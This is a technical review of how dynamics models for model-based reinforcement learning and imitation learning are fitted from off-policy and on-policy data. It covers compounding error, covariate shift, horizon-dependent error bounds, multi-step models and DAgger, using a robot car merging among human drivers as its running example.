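# Off-policy and on-policy learning of black-box dynamics models, and the cost of collecting data from people

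## The learning problem and its terms

A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and the action a system takes. Systems that plan ahead depend on such models. A helicopter autopilot or a self-driving car, for example, can simulate many courses of action and carry out only the one that scores best. Engineers sometimes derive the model from physics, but more often they fit it to data. Control engineers call fitting a model to data system identification. It is also the first step of model-based reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a dynamics model and then uses it to optimise its behaviour.

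A dynamics model can learn from data recorded earlier, while a person or an older controller was acting (off-policy data), or from data the system gathers while acting on its current model (on-policy data). The choice matters for any learned model, but it matters more around people, because the model must then predict what they do, and gathering new data means running an imperfect system among them.

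### The loop and the merging car

Engineers fit a model to the data they have, a planning algorithm uses the model to find good actions, the system carries out those actions, and its sensors record what happens. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) describe control engineers repeating these steps by hand, collecting more data wherever the model needs improvement, until they are satisfied with the controller. A purely off-policy method fits the model once and never updates it with data recorded during use.

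A car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks block the middle and right lanes some way ahead, and a driver is coming up from behind in the left lane. The car can merge ahead of her, which makes her slow down, or let her pass and merge behind her, which takes longer. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a version of this problem in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (HRI stands for human-robot interaction). The car's model might come from recordings of ordinary traffic in which nobody merged closely in front of anybody else.

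The state $s$ is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the position, speed and heading of both cars. An action $a$ is the car's acceleration and steering in one time step. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores each step, with points for progress and heavy deductions for collisions. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. People have policies in this sense too. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which a policy acts or a model predicts, and these two numbers often differ. For example, a car may drive for a minute but plan only a few seconds ahead, take the first action of its plan, then observe the new state and replan.

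Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole sequence $\tau$ of states and actions as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $T$ the true dynamics. The aim is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards along such sequences as large as possible, usually with a discount on later rewards. Engineers can change $\pi$ as they please. They can only estimate $T$, and their estimate $\hat{T}$ is the dynamics model.

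A rollout is the sequence of predictions made by applying $\hat{T}$ repeatedly in place of $T$. The planner computes a rollout for each candidate plan, adds up the rewards and keeps the plan with the highest total. One-step error measures how far off a single prediction is when it starts from a true, recorded state. Most training procedures minimise one-step error, although most planners use rollouts.

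A black-box model is one that researchers fit to data without building in assumptions about how the thing it models works. The term is a matter of degree, since someone still chooses the inputs and the type of model, usually a neural network. The network that Swamy and colleagues used has three layers of 128 units and predicts what a human driver will do from the recent history of both cars, the current state and the robot car's candidate plan. They compared it with a theory-of-mind model, which assumes that the driver acts to serve some goal and learns the goal from data. Their version assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features such as forward progress and distance from other cars, so only the weights have to be learned. If a theory-of-mind model includes a term for avoiding collisions, it already links a car cutting in to the driver braking, which a black-box network has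 to learn from data.

### The driver as part of the dynamics

It may seem odd to file a person under "dynamics", next to tyre friction. From the system's side there is no other place for her. Whatever the car cannot set directly belongs to the world that responds to its actions, and the driver's next move is part of that response. If $h$ stands for her action, $\pi_H$ for her policy and $F$ for the mechanics of the two vehicles, the dynamics break up as

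$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{h} \pi_H(h \mid s,a)\,F(s' \mid s,a,h).$$

Engineers know $F$ rather well, but the person's policy $\pi_H$ is hard to learn. Learning a dynamics model in this setting therefore largely means learning $\pi_H$.

The formula also shows that the definition of state is hard to meet when a person is involved. Positions and speeds may be enough to predict a vehicle, but the driver's next action also depends on whether she has looked in her mirror, how much of a hurry she is in and what she thinks the car is doing, none of which sensors report. Levine and colleagues describe the standard treatment of such cases, a partially observed decision process, in which the system receives observations that reveal only part of the state. Recent history is often used in place of the missing part, which is one reason to include it in the network's input.

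### Where the data come from

Data are on-policy if the system gathered them while following the policy derived from its current model. They are off-policy if the actions came from any other source, such as human drivers, a test controller, or the same car using an earlier model. Because the label depends on the current policy, on-policy data become off-policy once engineers refit the model and derive a new policy.

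Engineers can also sample states and actions from an exploration distribution, chosen so that the data cover more than the current policy would visit. For the merging car, this distribution would have to include pulling in close ahead of real drivers to see how they react.

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" and "off-policy" name kinds of algorithm. Levine and colleagues use "off-policy" for any algorithm that can learn from transitions collected by a policy other than the current one. Many such algorithms keep collecting data as they learn, whereas "offline" means learning from a fixed data set with no further interaction. In that vocabulary, a car that refits its model on everything it has ever recorded is an off-policy learner, even though its newest data is on-policy.

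The two usages also differ in substance. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. This value depends on $\pi$, so data gathered under another policy need careful handling. A dynamics model instead learns $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which does not depend on why the action was taken, so a recording of another driver's merge is as informative about that merge as the car's own attempt would be. Off-policy data therefore leave a dynamics model without examples of some states and actions, but do not bias it. This holds only if the state captures everything relevant. If drivers treat a robot car differently from a human-driven one, recordings of human drivers among themselves reflect slightly different dynamics from those the robot car will face.

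### How a model that fits its recordings goes wrong

A model can have a small one-step error on recordings and still produce bad driving. Compounding error, covariate shift and model exploitation can each cause this. They are different problems with different fixes, but writers often conflate them. For instance, *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods that learn by watching demonstrations, introduces model exploitation as a case of distribution shift.

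Compounding error comes from feeding predictions back as inputs. Suppose that in each half-second step the model overestimates the driver's braking by 0.2 metres per second. The error is hard to notice after one step, but after ten the predicted speed is 2 metres per second too low and the driver is about five metres further forward than predicted, roughly the length of the car that was meant to fit into the gap. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) calls such predictions "fake inputs" and proposes to avoid them with a model that predicts several steps ahead directly. The error can also grow suddenly. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a contact event, such as a gripper touching an object, even where the single-step error is small.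 A driver's decision to yield or to close the gap probably has a similar effect. Compounding error would appear even if the car's policy copied the recorded drivers exactly, and engineers can measure it without any new driving by rolling the model out along a recorded drive and comparing the predictions with the recording.

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use, while the relation to be learned stays the same. In the product formula, changing $\pi$ leads to different states even though $T$ stays the same. If every recorded gap was at least thirty metres and the new plan puts the car eight metres in front of the driver, the model has to extrapolate. In Ross and Bagnell's helicopter example, engineers fit a model to flights near a desired path, and the controller derived from that model steers into regions where the model is poor.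 Shorter rollouts do not solve the problem, because the prediction can be badly wrong at the first step there. More recordings of the old kind do not help either. The model needs data from the states the new policy visits, and usually nobody has such data until the policy has run.

Model exploitation arises because a planner searches for the plan with the highest score. If it compares a hundred plans using a model with random errors, the winning plan is more likely than the others to be one that the model overrates. Ross and Bagnell describe the mechanism in terms of cost. The model may badly underestimate the cost in regions that the training data rarely cover, and optimisation draws the policy to those regions. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states in which an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes,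 so average accuracy gives little protection. Exploitation differs from covariate shift in that the model's errors tend to be optimistic. A policy chosen at random would also take the car into unfamiliar states, but there would be no reason to expect the model to overrate it rather than underrate it. The sign of exploitation is a plan that scores far better in the model than on the road.

However, the search can miss pessimistic errors, which make a good action look bad. If the model wrongly predicts that the driver will hold her speed whatever happens, merging ahead looks hopeless, so the car waits, she passes, and the new record agrees with the prediction. A model that is right wherever its own policy goes and wrong elsewhere is a self-confirming model, and on-policy data alone never correct it. The car discovers optimistic errors when it acts on them and gets a worse result than predicted,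 but pessimistic errors can last indefinitely. Which kind the merging car makes depends on how its network extrapolates across the gap in the recordings, and testing on those recordings cannot reveal it.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the wider problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to predict the next step accurately, but the user wants good control. In their experiments, the likelihood that a model assigned to the next step did not always correlate with how well the controller performed. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the proposed remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and still described the question of how best to learn the model as unresolved. The mismatch also means that a model can be useful without being accurate everywhere. For example, the merging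 car's model can be wrong about drivers the car will never meet.

### People who adapt

So far $T$ has been fixed. It stays fixed when a driver brakes because a car pulls in ahead of her, since her reaction is part of $T$ and a good model includes it. But $T$ changes if, over a month of sharing the road with these cars, she learns that they always back off when she speeds up. The same state and the same action by the car then lead to a different next state.

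This is more than covariate shift, and refitting copes with it less well. Under covariate shift, old data come from the wrong parts of the input space but are still accurate. When the driver adapts, old data no longer describe them correctly, so a method that pools all its data will average last month's driver with today's. A model fitted closely to its own policy's data is vulnerable to this change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls such overfitting tolerable when there is a single task, but regards the underlying mismatch between model and policy as a critical problem once the environment changes.

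Adding the driver's memory to the state keeps $T$ fixed in theory, but the car cannot observe her memory. $T$ can even change immediately. In the simulation by Swamy and colleagues, the artificial driver responds to what the robot car plans to do next, so if a learner adjusts a policy directly, every adjustment alters the environment it is learning about. A human driver does something similar when she predicts a car's next move from its drift towards the lane marking.

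### Labelling and being modelled

Imitation learning, in which a system learns a policy by copying an expert, has the same trouble with new states. A car that copies human drivers drifts into situations the drivers never got into, so its training does not cover them. The remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which runs the current policy, adds the resulting data to all earlier data and refits the policy. But running the policy yields only the states, so an expert has to judge the right action in each one. In the analysis that Levine and colleagues present, the gain from collecting new states depends on having access to the optimal action for every one of them.

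For a dynamics model, the missing label is the next state, which sensors can record without an annotator. When a car merges, for example, they record what the driver does next. This makes refitting a dynamics model look cheaper, and it often is in a laboratory with a robot arm and a box of blocks.

An expert who labels states for an imitation learner can do it afterwards from a recording, which takes only her time. For a dynamics model of driving, the label is the next state, and it comes from a real interaction on the road. When a car merges, the other driver provides that label by braking. She may not know that she is providing data, and she is at risk if the model predicted her behavior wrongly. According to Swamy and colleagues, such interaction becomes prohibitive when the method needs a lot of it, or when the robot performs badly at first, while its model is still poor.

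## Theory of how prediction errors grow over a horizon

Engineers would need less live interaction if a model that fits its recordings stayed accurate over a whole manoeuvre. Most of the theory on this question comes from imitation learning and concerns behaviour cloning, in which a learner fits a policy to an expert's recorded states and actions by supervised learning and then acts alone. A black-box model of a driver is a clone of the driver's policy, and in a rollout it acts alone, so much of the theory applies to it too. This section follows the literature in using $T$ for the number of steps, and writes the true dynamics, previously $T$, as $f$.

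### The quadratic bound

The cost of a clone's mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon, as Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let the expert always take the same action in the same state, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the clone picks a different action at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon_t$, and $\epsilon$ is the average of these probabilities over all $T$ steps. Now run the expert and the clone side by side, from the same start and with the same luck. They stay together until the clone's first mistake, and the probability that this mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on the clone may be in states that the expert never visited, about which its training error gives no information. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain, while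 the expert pays nothing. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\epsilon_t\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;\epsilon T^2 .$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that mistake can affect. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, gives the same sum and attributes the square to an inability to recover after a mistake. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, which is already the highest possible cost. The bound is therefore informative only when $T < 1/\epsilon$.

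A clone that stays lost for good is an extreme case, but errors that sometimes cancel can also grow quadratically. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006. A model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, and it errs at rate $\epsilon$. In use it has only its own previous prediction to work from, and its expected number of mistakes over $T$ items can be

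$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

This formula can be reproduced with the example of a driver who decides to yield and doesn't change her mind. At each step the model should copy the previous label, "yielding" or "not yielding", but with probability $\epsilon$ it flips the label. After one flip, every prediction is wrong until another flip corrects the label. The prediction at step $t$ is wrong when the number of flips so far is odd, which has probability $\tfrac12\left(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\right)$. Adding these probabilities over $T$ steps gives the formula.

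For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the model makes about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if it always received the correct previous label. By the last step it is wrong 43% of the time, which is little better than chance. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a smaller error rate. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the model makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the mistakes.

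The extra cost can grow linearly with $T$ instead of quadratically if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues prove a bound of $uT\epsilon$ on this cost, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On an empty motorway a good driver corrects a small drift within seconds, so $u$ is small and does not grow with $T$. But $\epsilon$ here is the error rate in the states that the clone itself visits. Recordings of the expert are not enough to estimate that rate, so DAgger collects data under the learner's own policy.

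### Errors in continuous states

A predicted speed or position is almost never exactly right, so for continuous states the size of the error matters more than the number of mistakes. Suppose engineers roll out a model $\hat f$ along a recorded drive, feeding in the actions the car took. Let $s_t$ be the recorded state, $\hat s_t$ the predicted state and $e_t = \lVert \hat s_t - s_t\rVert$ the distance between them. Assume the one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ at every recorded state.

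The growth of $e_t$ depends on how sensitive the model is to its input. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $L$ times that distance. With $L = 0.9$ the model shrinks any difference between two inputs by at least a tenth, and with $L = 1.1$ it may enlarge the difference by a tenth. The error after one more step then has two parts:

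$$e_{t+1}\;\le\;\lVert \hat f(\hat s_t)-\hat f(s_t)\rVert+\lVert \hat f(s_t)-f(s_t)\rVert\;\le\;L\,e_t+\epsilon .$$

The $L\,e_t$ term is the old error, which the model has passed on, and $\epsilon$ is the new error of this step. The rollout starts from a true state, so $e_0 = 0$, and repeating the inequality $h$ times gives

$$e_h\;\le\;\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1})\;=\;\epsilon\,\frac{L^h-1}{L-1},$$

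or simply $\epsilon h$ when $L = 1$. For a one-step error of 0.01 the bound takes these values:

| Steps $h$ | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

Over ten steps the three cases look much alike, so testing on short rollouts may not be enough to tell which one applies. Over fifty steps they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. When $L$ exceeds 1, a more accurate model helps less than one might expect. At $L = 1.1$, halving the one-step error lets the rollout run about seven steps longer before it reaches the same bound.

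For human behaviour, $L$ can be below or above 1. A driver who follows another car at a steady distance corrects gaps that are too long or too short, so an error in the predicted gap tends to shrink. When a driver is deciding whether to let another car in, a half-metre difference in the gap may change her decision, and within a few seconds the two choices lead to positions many metres apart. If her decision switches abruptly at some gap, no finite $L$ describes her behaviour there, and the same is true of a model that reproduces the switch.

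The robot car's policy also affects $L$. The derivation took the car's actions from the recording, so an error in the predicted state could not change them. If the car reacts to predicted states, a small error can change its action, and $L$ then applies to the model and the policy together. A policy that brakes hard at one gap and accelerates at a slightly longer one can push $L$ above 1 even if the model of the driver is smooth.

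### What a worst-case bound predicts

Both bounds give the largest error compatible with their assumptions. A small bound therefore guarantees a small error, but the actual error may be far below a large bound. The earlier model, which overestimates a driver's braking by 0.2 metres per second in every half-second step, has a position error of about 5 metres after ten steps and about 120 metres after fifty. With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, the rule that updates position and speed has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.28, because each step adds half of any speed error to the position error. For fifty steps, the bound allows an error of about 170,000. It is this large because it assumes that every error points in the direction that grows fastest at every step, which rarely happens in real rollouts.

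Ross and colleagues call the quadratic bound tight, which means that some policy with error rate $\epsilon$ attains the quadratic growth on some problem. But a learning algorithm need not produce that policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on the example from the 2010 paper, behaviour cloning matches the expert's performance after training on a single demonstration.

Rajaraman and colleagues then construct a harder family of problems, in which $N$ demonstrations always leave some states unseen and a learner that enters an unseen state is unlikely to recover. On these problems every learner falls short of the expert by on the order of $|S|T^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, even if it can choose its own actions and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. They warn against concluding that interactive methods such as DAgger have no advantage over cloning, since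 practical problems have more structure than the worst case.

The bounds are most useful for identifying which properties determine how errors grow, such as whether people's reactions damp small differences and whether mistakes can be repaired. Finding how fast errors typically grow in a given system requires measuring its error curves.

### When fixed demonstrations are enough

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra challenged the view that the error from learning from fixed demonstrations must grow with the square of the horizon. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. According to the summary by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a longer horizon may not harm a learner that minimises this loss.

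A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the expert follows one of a million candidate deterministic rules, and the learner has 1,000 recordings of complete drives. Any mistake on a recording makes the logarithmic loss infinite, so the learner keeps only rules that reproduce every recording exactly. A rule that makes at least one mistake in a fraction $\delta$ of all drives passes this test with probability $(1-\delta)^{1000}$. For $\delta = 1.84\%$, the chance that any such rule among the million passes is about 1%. The learner can therefore be 99% sure that its rule matches the expert throughout at least 98% of drives.

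This calculation does not depend on the length of a drive. A longer drive gives the clone more chances to go wrong, but it also provides more training examples, which make a bad rule easier to detect. If the total penalty for a drive lies between 0 and $R$, the clone's expected extra penalty is at most $R\delta$. This bound does not depend on the horizon when the only penalty is for a collision at the end ($R = 1$), but it grows linearly with the horizon when every step can incur a penalty of 1 ($R = T$).

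This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which holds the error rate per step constant as $T$ grows. In the example, the whole drive has a constant chance $\delta$ of containing a mistake, so the error rate per step may fall as $1/T$. Substituting $\epsilon = \delta/T$ into $\epsilon T^2$ gives $\delta T$, the linear result.

The guarantee excludes many problems because it requires that the candidates include the expert's true rule, that the total cost stay within a limited range, and that the set of candidates not grow quickly with the horizon. The setting of Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound violates the last condition, because their expert may use a different rule at every time step. The number of candidate rules then grows exponentially with $T$, so its logarithm, which determines how many recordings the learner needs, grows in proportion to $T$. Since the total cost can also grow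 to $T$, the dependence on $T$ becomes quadratic again. A driver who reacts to traffic the same way throughout a journey meets the last condition, but one who grows impatient meets it only if the model's input shows how long she has been waiting.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The calculation with a million rules fails for continuous actions such as steering and acceleration, because it counts a drive as correct only if the clone takes exactly the expert's action at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that has to recover a smooth function from $n$ exact samples. The learner can reduce its average error to about $1/n$, but in the worst case the probability that it gives exactly the right value at a new point is zero. A clone can therefore be within a thousandth of the expert's steering angle everywhere and still count as wrong at every step. Rounding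 angles to a grid does not solve the problem, because the rounding errors can compound.

They also prove that errors can grow exponentially even when the dynamics are smooth and stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert acts. In their problems, the clone's error in use is at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's data, up to a ceiling set by the smoothness of the clone's policy. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 11 for 50 steps, 132 for 100 and 17,000 for 200.

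This is consistent with the Lipschitz bound, in which errors level off when $L$ is below 1, because a system that is stable under the expert can be unstable under a close copy of the expert. For example, there could be two vehicles, each with a driver who handles it well. Either vehicle also settles down if nobody touches the controls, but if the two drivers swap vehicles, small deviations grow at every step. The learner has recordings from one vehicle and cannot tell from them which of the two it is. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both but would not imitate the driver, and any simple policy that imitates well makes one of the vehicles unstable. If the clone's policy did keep the true system stable, its error in use would be at most a constant times its training error.

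The theorem covers every learner that works from recordings alone, including methods that infer the expert's goals, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and is either deterministic or has random noise that is the same in every state. More complicated policies can avoid the error growth that the theorem proves for these simple ones. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, a clone trained on squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions through a more flexible random process, did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time without observing the state in between. Random controls produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate because the system was stable, and in the long run random controls beat all the learned policies. When the system is unstable without control,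 every method that uses only demonstrations has exponential error growth in the worst case.

Ordinary cloning works with limited compounding of errors if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations spread widely enough over the surrounding states. Such demonstrations show how the expert reacts to small deviations, information that the learner in the two-vehicle example lacked. Skilled drivers stay close to the middle of the lane and keep regular gaps, so ordinary traffic recordings probably show few such deviations. Demonstrations that include disturbances and corrections would help most.

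Foster, Block and Misra assume that the learner can match the expert's distribution of whole trajectories, which is realistic when there are a few discrete actions. Simchowitz and colleagues instead study a deterministic expert with continuous actions, whose trajectory distribution no learner can match, and they assume that the learner does not know the dynamics.

Human drivers' actions are continuous but vary even in the same situation, so a model's distribution of actions can match theirs. Suppose a driver's acceleration varies around her usual response with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, and a model has the same standard deviation but its mean is off by 0.05 in every state. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For normally distributed accelerations, the squared distance between real and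 simulated drives of $h$ steps is $1-\exp(-h\,\delta^2/8\sigma^2)$, where $\delta$ is the model's error and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Over fifty steps this is 0.06, so the drives are hard to tell apart. If both standard deviations were ten times smaller, the same model error would give 0.998. A guarantee based on logarithmic loss is therefore more useful for people whose actions vary more, provided the model predicts a distribution instead of a single action.

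### From clones to models of people

These theorems apply to a model of a driver if the driver is treated as the expert, the model as the clone, and the recordings as the demonstrations. The environment is then the mechanics of both vehicles and the behaviour of the robot car. The cost can be any score between 0 and 1 per step, including the one the robot car's planner uses. The simulated drive matches the real one until the model's first wrong prediction, so the argument for the quadratic bound also limits how far the score in simulation can be above or below the score on the road.

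Models of people have one advantage over ordinary clones, which is that engineers know the mechanics of the vehicles and the robot car's policy, so they can compute how the driver's environment responds to each of her actions. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies when the dynamics are unknown. With known dynamics, a learner could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, although the search might take too long in practice. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a learner given the transitions can reduce the growth of error from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$ when the expert is deterministic. Using the known dynamics to train a driver model would mean running it in a simulator during training and penalising rollouts that stray from recorded traffic.

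These results assume that the robot car behaves as the car in the recordings did. An imitation learner changes only its own policy, and its environment stays the same. But a planner then changes the robot car's policy, which causes covariate shift, and the theorems do not bound the error rate in the new situations.

A low average error on the recordings can hide a serious error of this kind. Suppose a model is wrong half the time when a car merges closely ahead, and almost never otherwise. If close merges make up 2% of the recorded states, the model's error rate on the recordings is about 1%. If the car spends 40% of its time in close merges under the new policy, the error rate rises to about 20%. The coverage ratio for these states is 20, because the new policy visits them twenty times as often as the recordings do. If the recordings contain no close merges, the ratio is infinite, and only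 assumptions about how the model extrapolates can limit the error. This holds even if the model fits the recorded traffic perfectly or has $L$ below 1.

### Training on several steps at once

Engineers can try to reduce compounding error by training the model on several steps, in one of two ways. They can use the direct multi-step model mentioned earlier, which has a separate predictor for each step ahead. Each predictor takes the current observation and the planned actions as input. Or they can keep a one-step model but choose its parameters so that both its single predictions and its rollouts match the recordings.

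In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026), Somalwar, Lee and colleagues compare both with an ordinary one-step model. They analyse linear systems with random noise, in which the next state is a matrix times the current state, plus the effect of the control input. The outcome depends on whether the model receives the full state.

If it does, the ordinary one-step model has the lowest error given plenty of data, followed by the one-step model trained on rollouts and then the direct model. All three errors shrink in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, so the methods differ only by a constant factor.

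In the smallest case, the state is a single number that follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + \text{noise}$, with noise of variance 1, and the aim is to predict two steps ahead. A one-step model estimates $a$ and squares it. A direct model estimates the two-step coefficient $a^2$ without using the fact that it is a square. From the formulas in the paper, the excess squared error is $4a^2/N$ for the one-step model and $(1+3a^2)/N$ for the direct model. At $a = 0.5$ these are $1/N$ and $1.75/N$, and at $a = 0.9$ they are $3.24/N$ and $3.43/N$. The direct model has to learn from data what the one-step model gets by multiplication, and each of its training examples contains the noise of two steps. With a longer horizon it also has more parameters to estimate. The one-step model trained on rollouts still uses multiplication, but the extra noise affects it too.

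When sensors show only part of the state, the order reverses, and predicting several steps ahead directly is more accurate than rolling out a one-step model. Suppose the same number $x_t$ reaches the model through a noisy sensor, and 80% of the variance in the readings comes from $x_t$ itself. With $a = 0.9$, the best prediction of the next reading is the current one multiplied by $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A rollout applies this factor at every step, so its prediction five steps ahead is 19% of the original reading. But the noise in that reading should be corrected for only once, so the best direct prediction is $0.9^5 \times 0.8$, or 47% of the reading. More data do not help the one-step model, because 0.72 is already the best factor for predicting the next reading, which is what it was trained to do.

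The general proof by Somalwar and colleagues follows the same logic. The direct model minimises the multi-step error over all linear predictors. The one-step model trained on rollouts minimises the same error over the smaller set of predictors that repeat a single step. The ordinary one-step model also belongs to that smaller set but is chosen by a different criterion. With unlimited data, the direct model therefore has the lowest multi-step error and the ordinary one-step model the highest, although ties are possible. A rollout can also retain too much of the past state instead of too little. In one of their examples, the slowest component of the true system is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, while the fitted one-step model multiplies its prediction by 0.99. After fifty steps, less than 1% of the component remains in the true system, compared with about 60% in the model.

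When people are modelled, the state is nearly always only partly observed, and a hidden state such as a driver's hurry may last for many seconds. A one-step model averages over hurried and unhurried drivers at every step, so its rollout drifts towards the behaviour of an average driver. A direct model can learn how a driver's low speed now relates to her position five seconds later. All three models in the comparison use only the latest observation, though, and adding recent history may restore some of the one-step model's advantage.

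Better predictions mostly led to better control in their experiments. The exception was a fully observed system, where controllers built on the direct model outperformed those built on the one-step model trained on rollouts, although the direct model predicted less well. The choice of model mattered more in a partly observed system, where in one setting only the direct model produced a controller that kept the system stable. The ranking of prediction errors also held in a small nonlinear system, over horizons of 5 to 25 steps and with 300 observations in each data set. This is encouraging, but one small test is weak evidence about neural networks trained on human behaviour.

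The comparison also assumes that control inputs are drawn at random, independently of earlier events. In recorded traffic, a car often merges because the driver behind has already begun to make room. A direct model that takes the whole merge as its input can therefore learn to associate merging with being let in, and it will then overestimate how readily drivers yield to a car that merges whether or not they have made room. Longer training horizons do not correct this error, since every recording contains the same pattern. Data as Demonstrator, which trains a one-step model to correct its own rollouts, does not correct it either, because its targets also come from the recordings.

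## Theory of refitting a model on the data its own plans produce

To correct an error that every recording shares, engineers have to run the system and record what happens, which they did long before there was a theory of it. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) taught a robot arm to swing up a pendulum, where mimicking a demonstrated motion was not enough. The robot learned a reward function from the demonstration and a dynamics model from its own repeated attempts, then computed a policy from the two. They also found that adding a component that learned without the model helped compensate for errors in the model's structure.

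### Learning from failed plans

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out conditions under which such a loop must succeed. Earlier algorithms with guarantees deliberately steered the system into poorly modelled states until the model was accurate wherever the system could go. This is dangerous with a helicopter. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the limits of flight by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air.

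The algorithm starts with a teacher demonstrating the task and has no exploration step. Engineers then fit a model to all the data so far, compute the best policy under that model and try it on the real system. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, they stop. Otherwise they add the failed trial to the data and fit the model again.

The proof starts from a lemma about evaluating a policy in an imperfect model. As in the previous section, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and $R$. Call a state and action well modelled if the predicted and true probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\delta$, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. If a policy stays among well-modelled states and actions for a whole run with probability at least $1-\eta$, the model's estimate of its total reward is off by at most

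$$T^2\delta R+\eta\, T R .$$

For $T = 100$, $R = 1$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this is 2 out of a possible 100.

The teacher's demonstrations make the model accurate along the teacher's path, so the model estimates the teacher's total reward correctly. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it chooses must score at least as well in the model. If that policy does clearly worse than the teacher's in reality, the model must have overestimated its reward, and by the lemma the trial must have a fair chance of visiting badly modelled states. Failed trials therefore supply data where the model is wrong. The model can improve only a limited number of times before it is accurate everywhere, which limits the number of failures.

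The argument assumes that the true system belongs to the class of models that the engineers fit. Abbeel and Ng prove the result for systems with finitely many states, where the model is a table of probabilities, and for systems whose next state is a linear function of known features, plus noise. In a table, data about one state never affect the entry for another. But fitting a neural network that predicts a driver more closely to the failed trials may make it less accurate along the teacher's path, and then the first step of the proof fails.

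### DAgger and the price of a mistake

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced for imitation learning, is a similar loop in which an expert labels the states the learner reaches. It does not assume that the learner can represent the expert exactly. The expert acts in the first round, and after the last round engineers keep the policy that does best in validation. They can let the expert take over at random for a share of the steps, shrinking that share each round, because early policies often reach states that a better policy would never visit.

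In one DAgger experiment, with the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recordings did not include the right action for a character standing directly against one. A policy cloned from these recordings often got stuck there, and more recordings of the expert did not help. Under DAgger, the learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labeled that position with the right action, and the learner learned to free itself.

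The bound $uT\epsilon$ from the previous section comes from replacing the expert with the clone one step at a time. Here $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost when the expert then repairs it. If the clone acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest, giving the clone one more step changes nothing when it picks the expert's action. If it picks another, the expert takes over in a worse position, and the total cost rises by at most $u$. The clone takes over $T$ steps in this way and errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of them, so its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$.

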